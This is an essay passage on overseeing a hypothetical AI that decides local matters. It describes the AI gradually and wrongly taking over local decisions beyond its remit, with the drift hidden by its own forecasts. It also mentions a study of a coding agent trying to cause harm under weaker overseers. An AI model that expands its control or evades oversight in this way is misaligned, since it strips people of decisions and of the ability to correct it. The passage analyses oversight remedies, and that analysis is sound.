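The pressure to expand that Rost described would apply even to a well-meaning machine. Its errors would also build up if they all ran in one direction and nobody reversed them. If the machine wrongly took over 1% of the remaining local decisions each year, after fifty years it would have taken about 40% of the original total. People might not notice, because the best evidence of what would otherwise have happened would be the machine's own forecasts.

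One remedy is to have someone else do the classifying. A second AI could check the first, though this would help little if both had learned the same mistakes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) combined the judgements of several weaker overseers to restrain a stronger coding agent that was trying to cause harm. The method becomes stricter after it observes a failure, but if the machine wrongly took over the village's vote, there might be no visible failure to observe.

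Yudkowsky considered giving a person the power to review the machine's planned outcome and veto it. A human court could have a similar veto whenever the machine proposed to take over a local decision. A short list of acts that the machine may prevent, like the narrow mandate of a world enforcer, would make the court's job easier. But judges who couldn't follow the machine's reasoning might do more harm than good. Suppose the machine proposes 1,000 takeovers, of which 990 are justified, and the judges block 10% of them roughly at random. On average, they will stop one unjustified takeover and 99 justified ones.

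That could still be worthwhile if a wrong takeover would be permanent and the machine could propose a blocked one again the next year with better evidence. A year's delay over shop hours would mean another year of traffic in the next town, but the same delay would be disastrous when an attack might be hours away.
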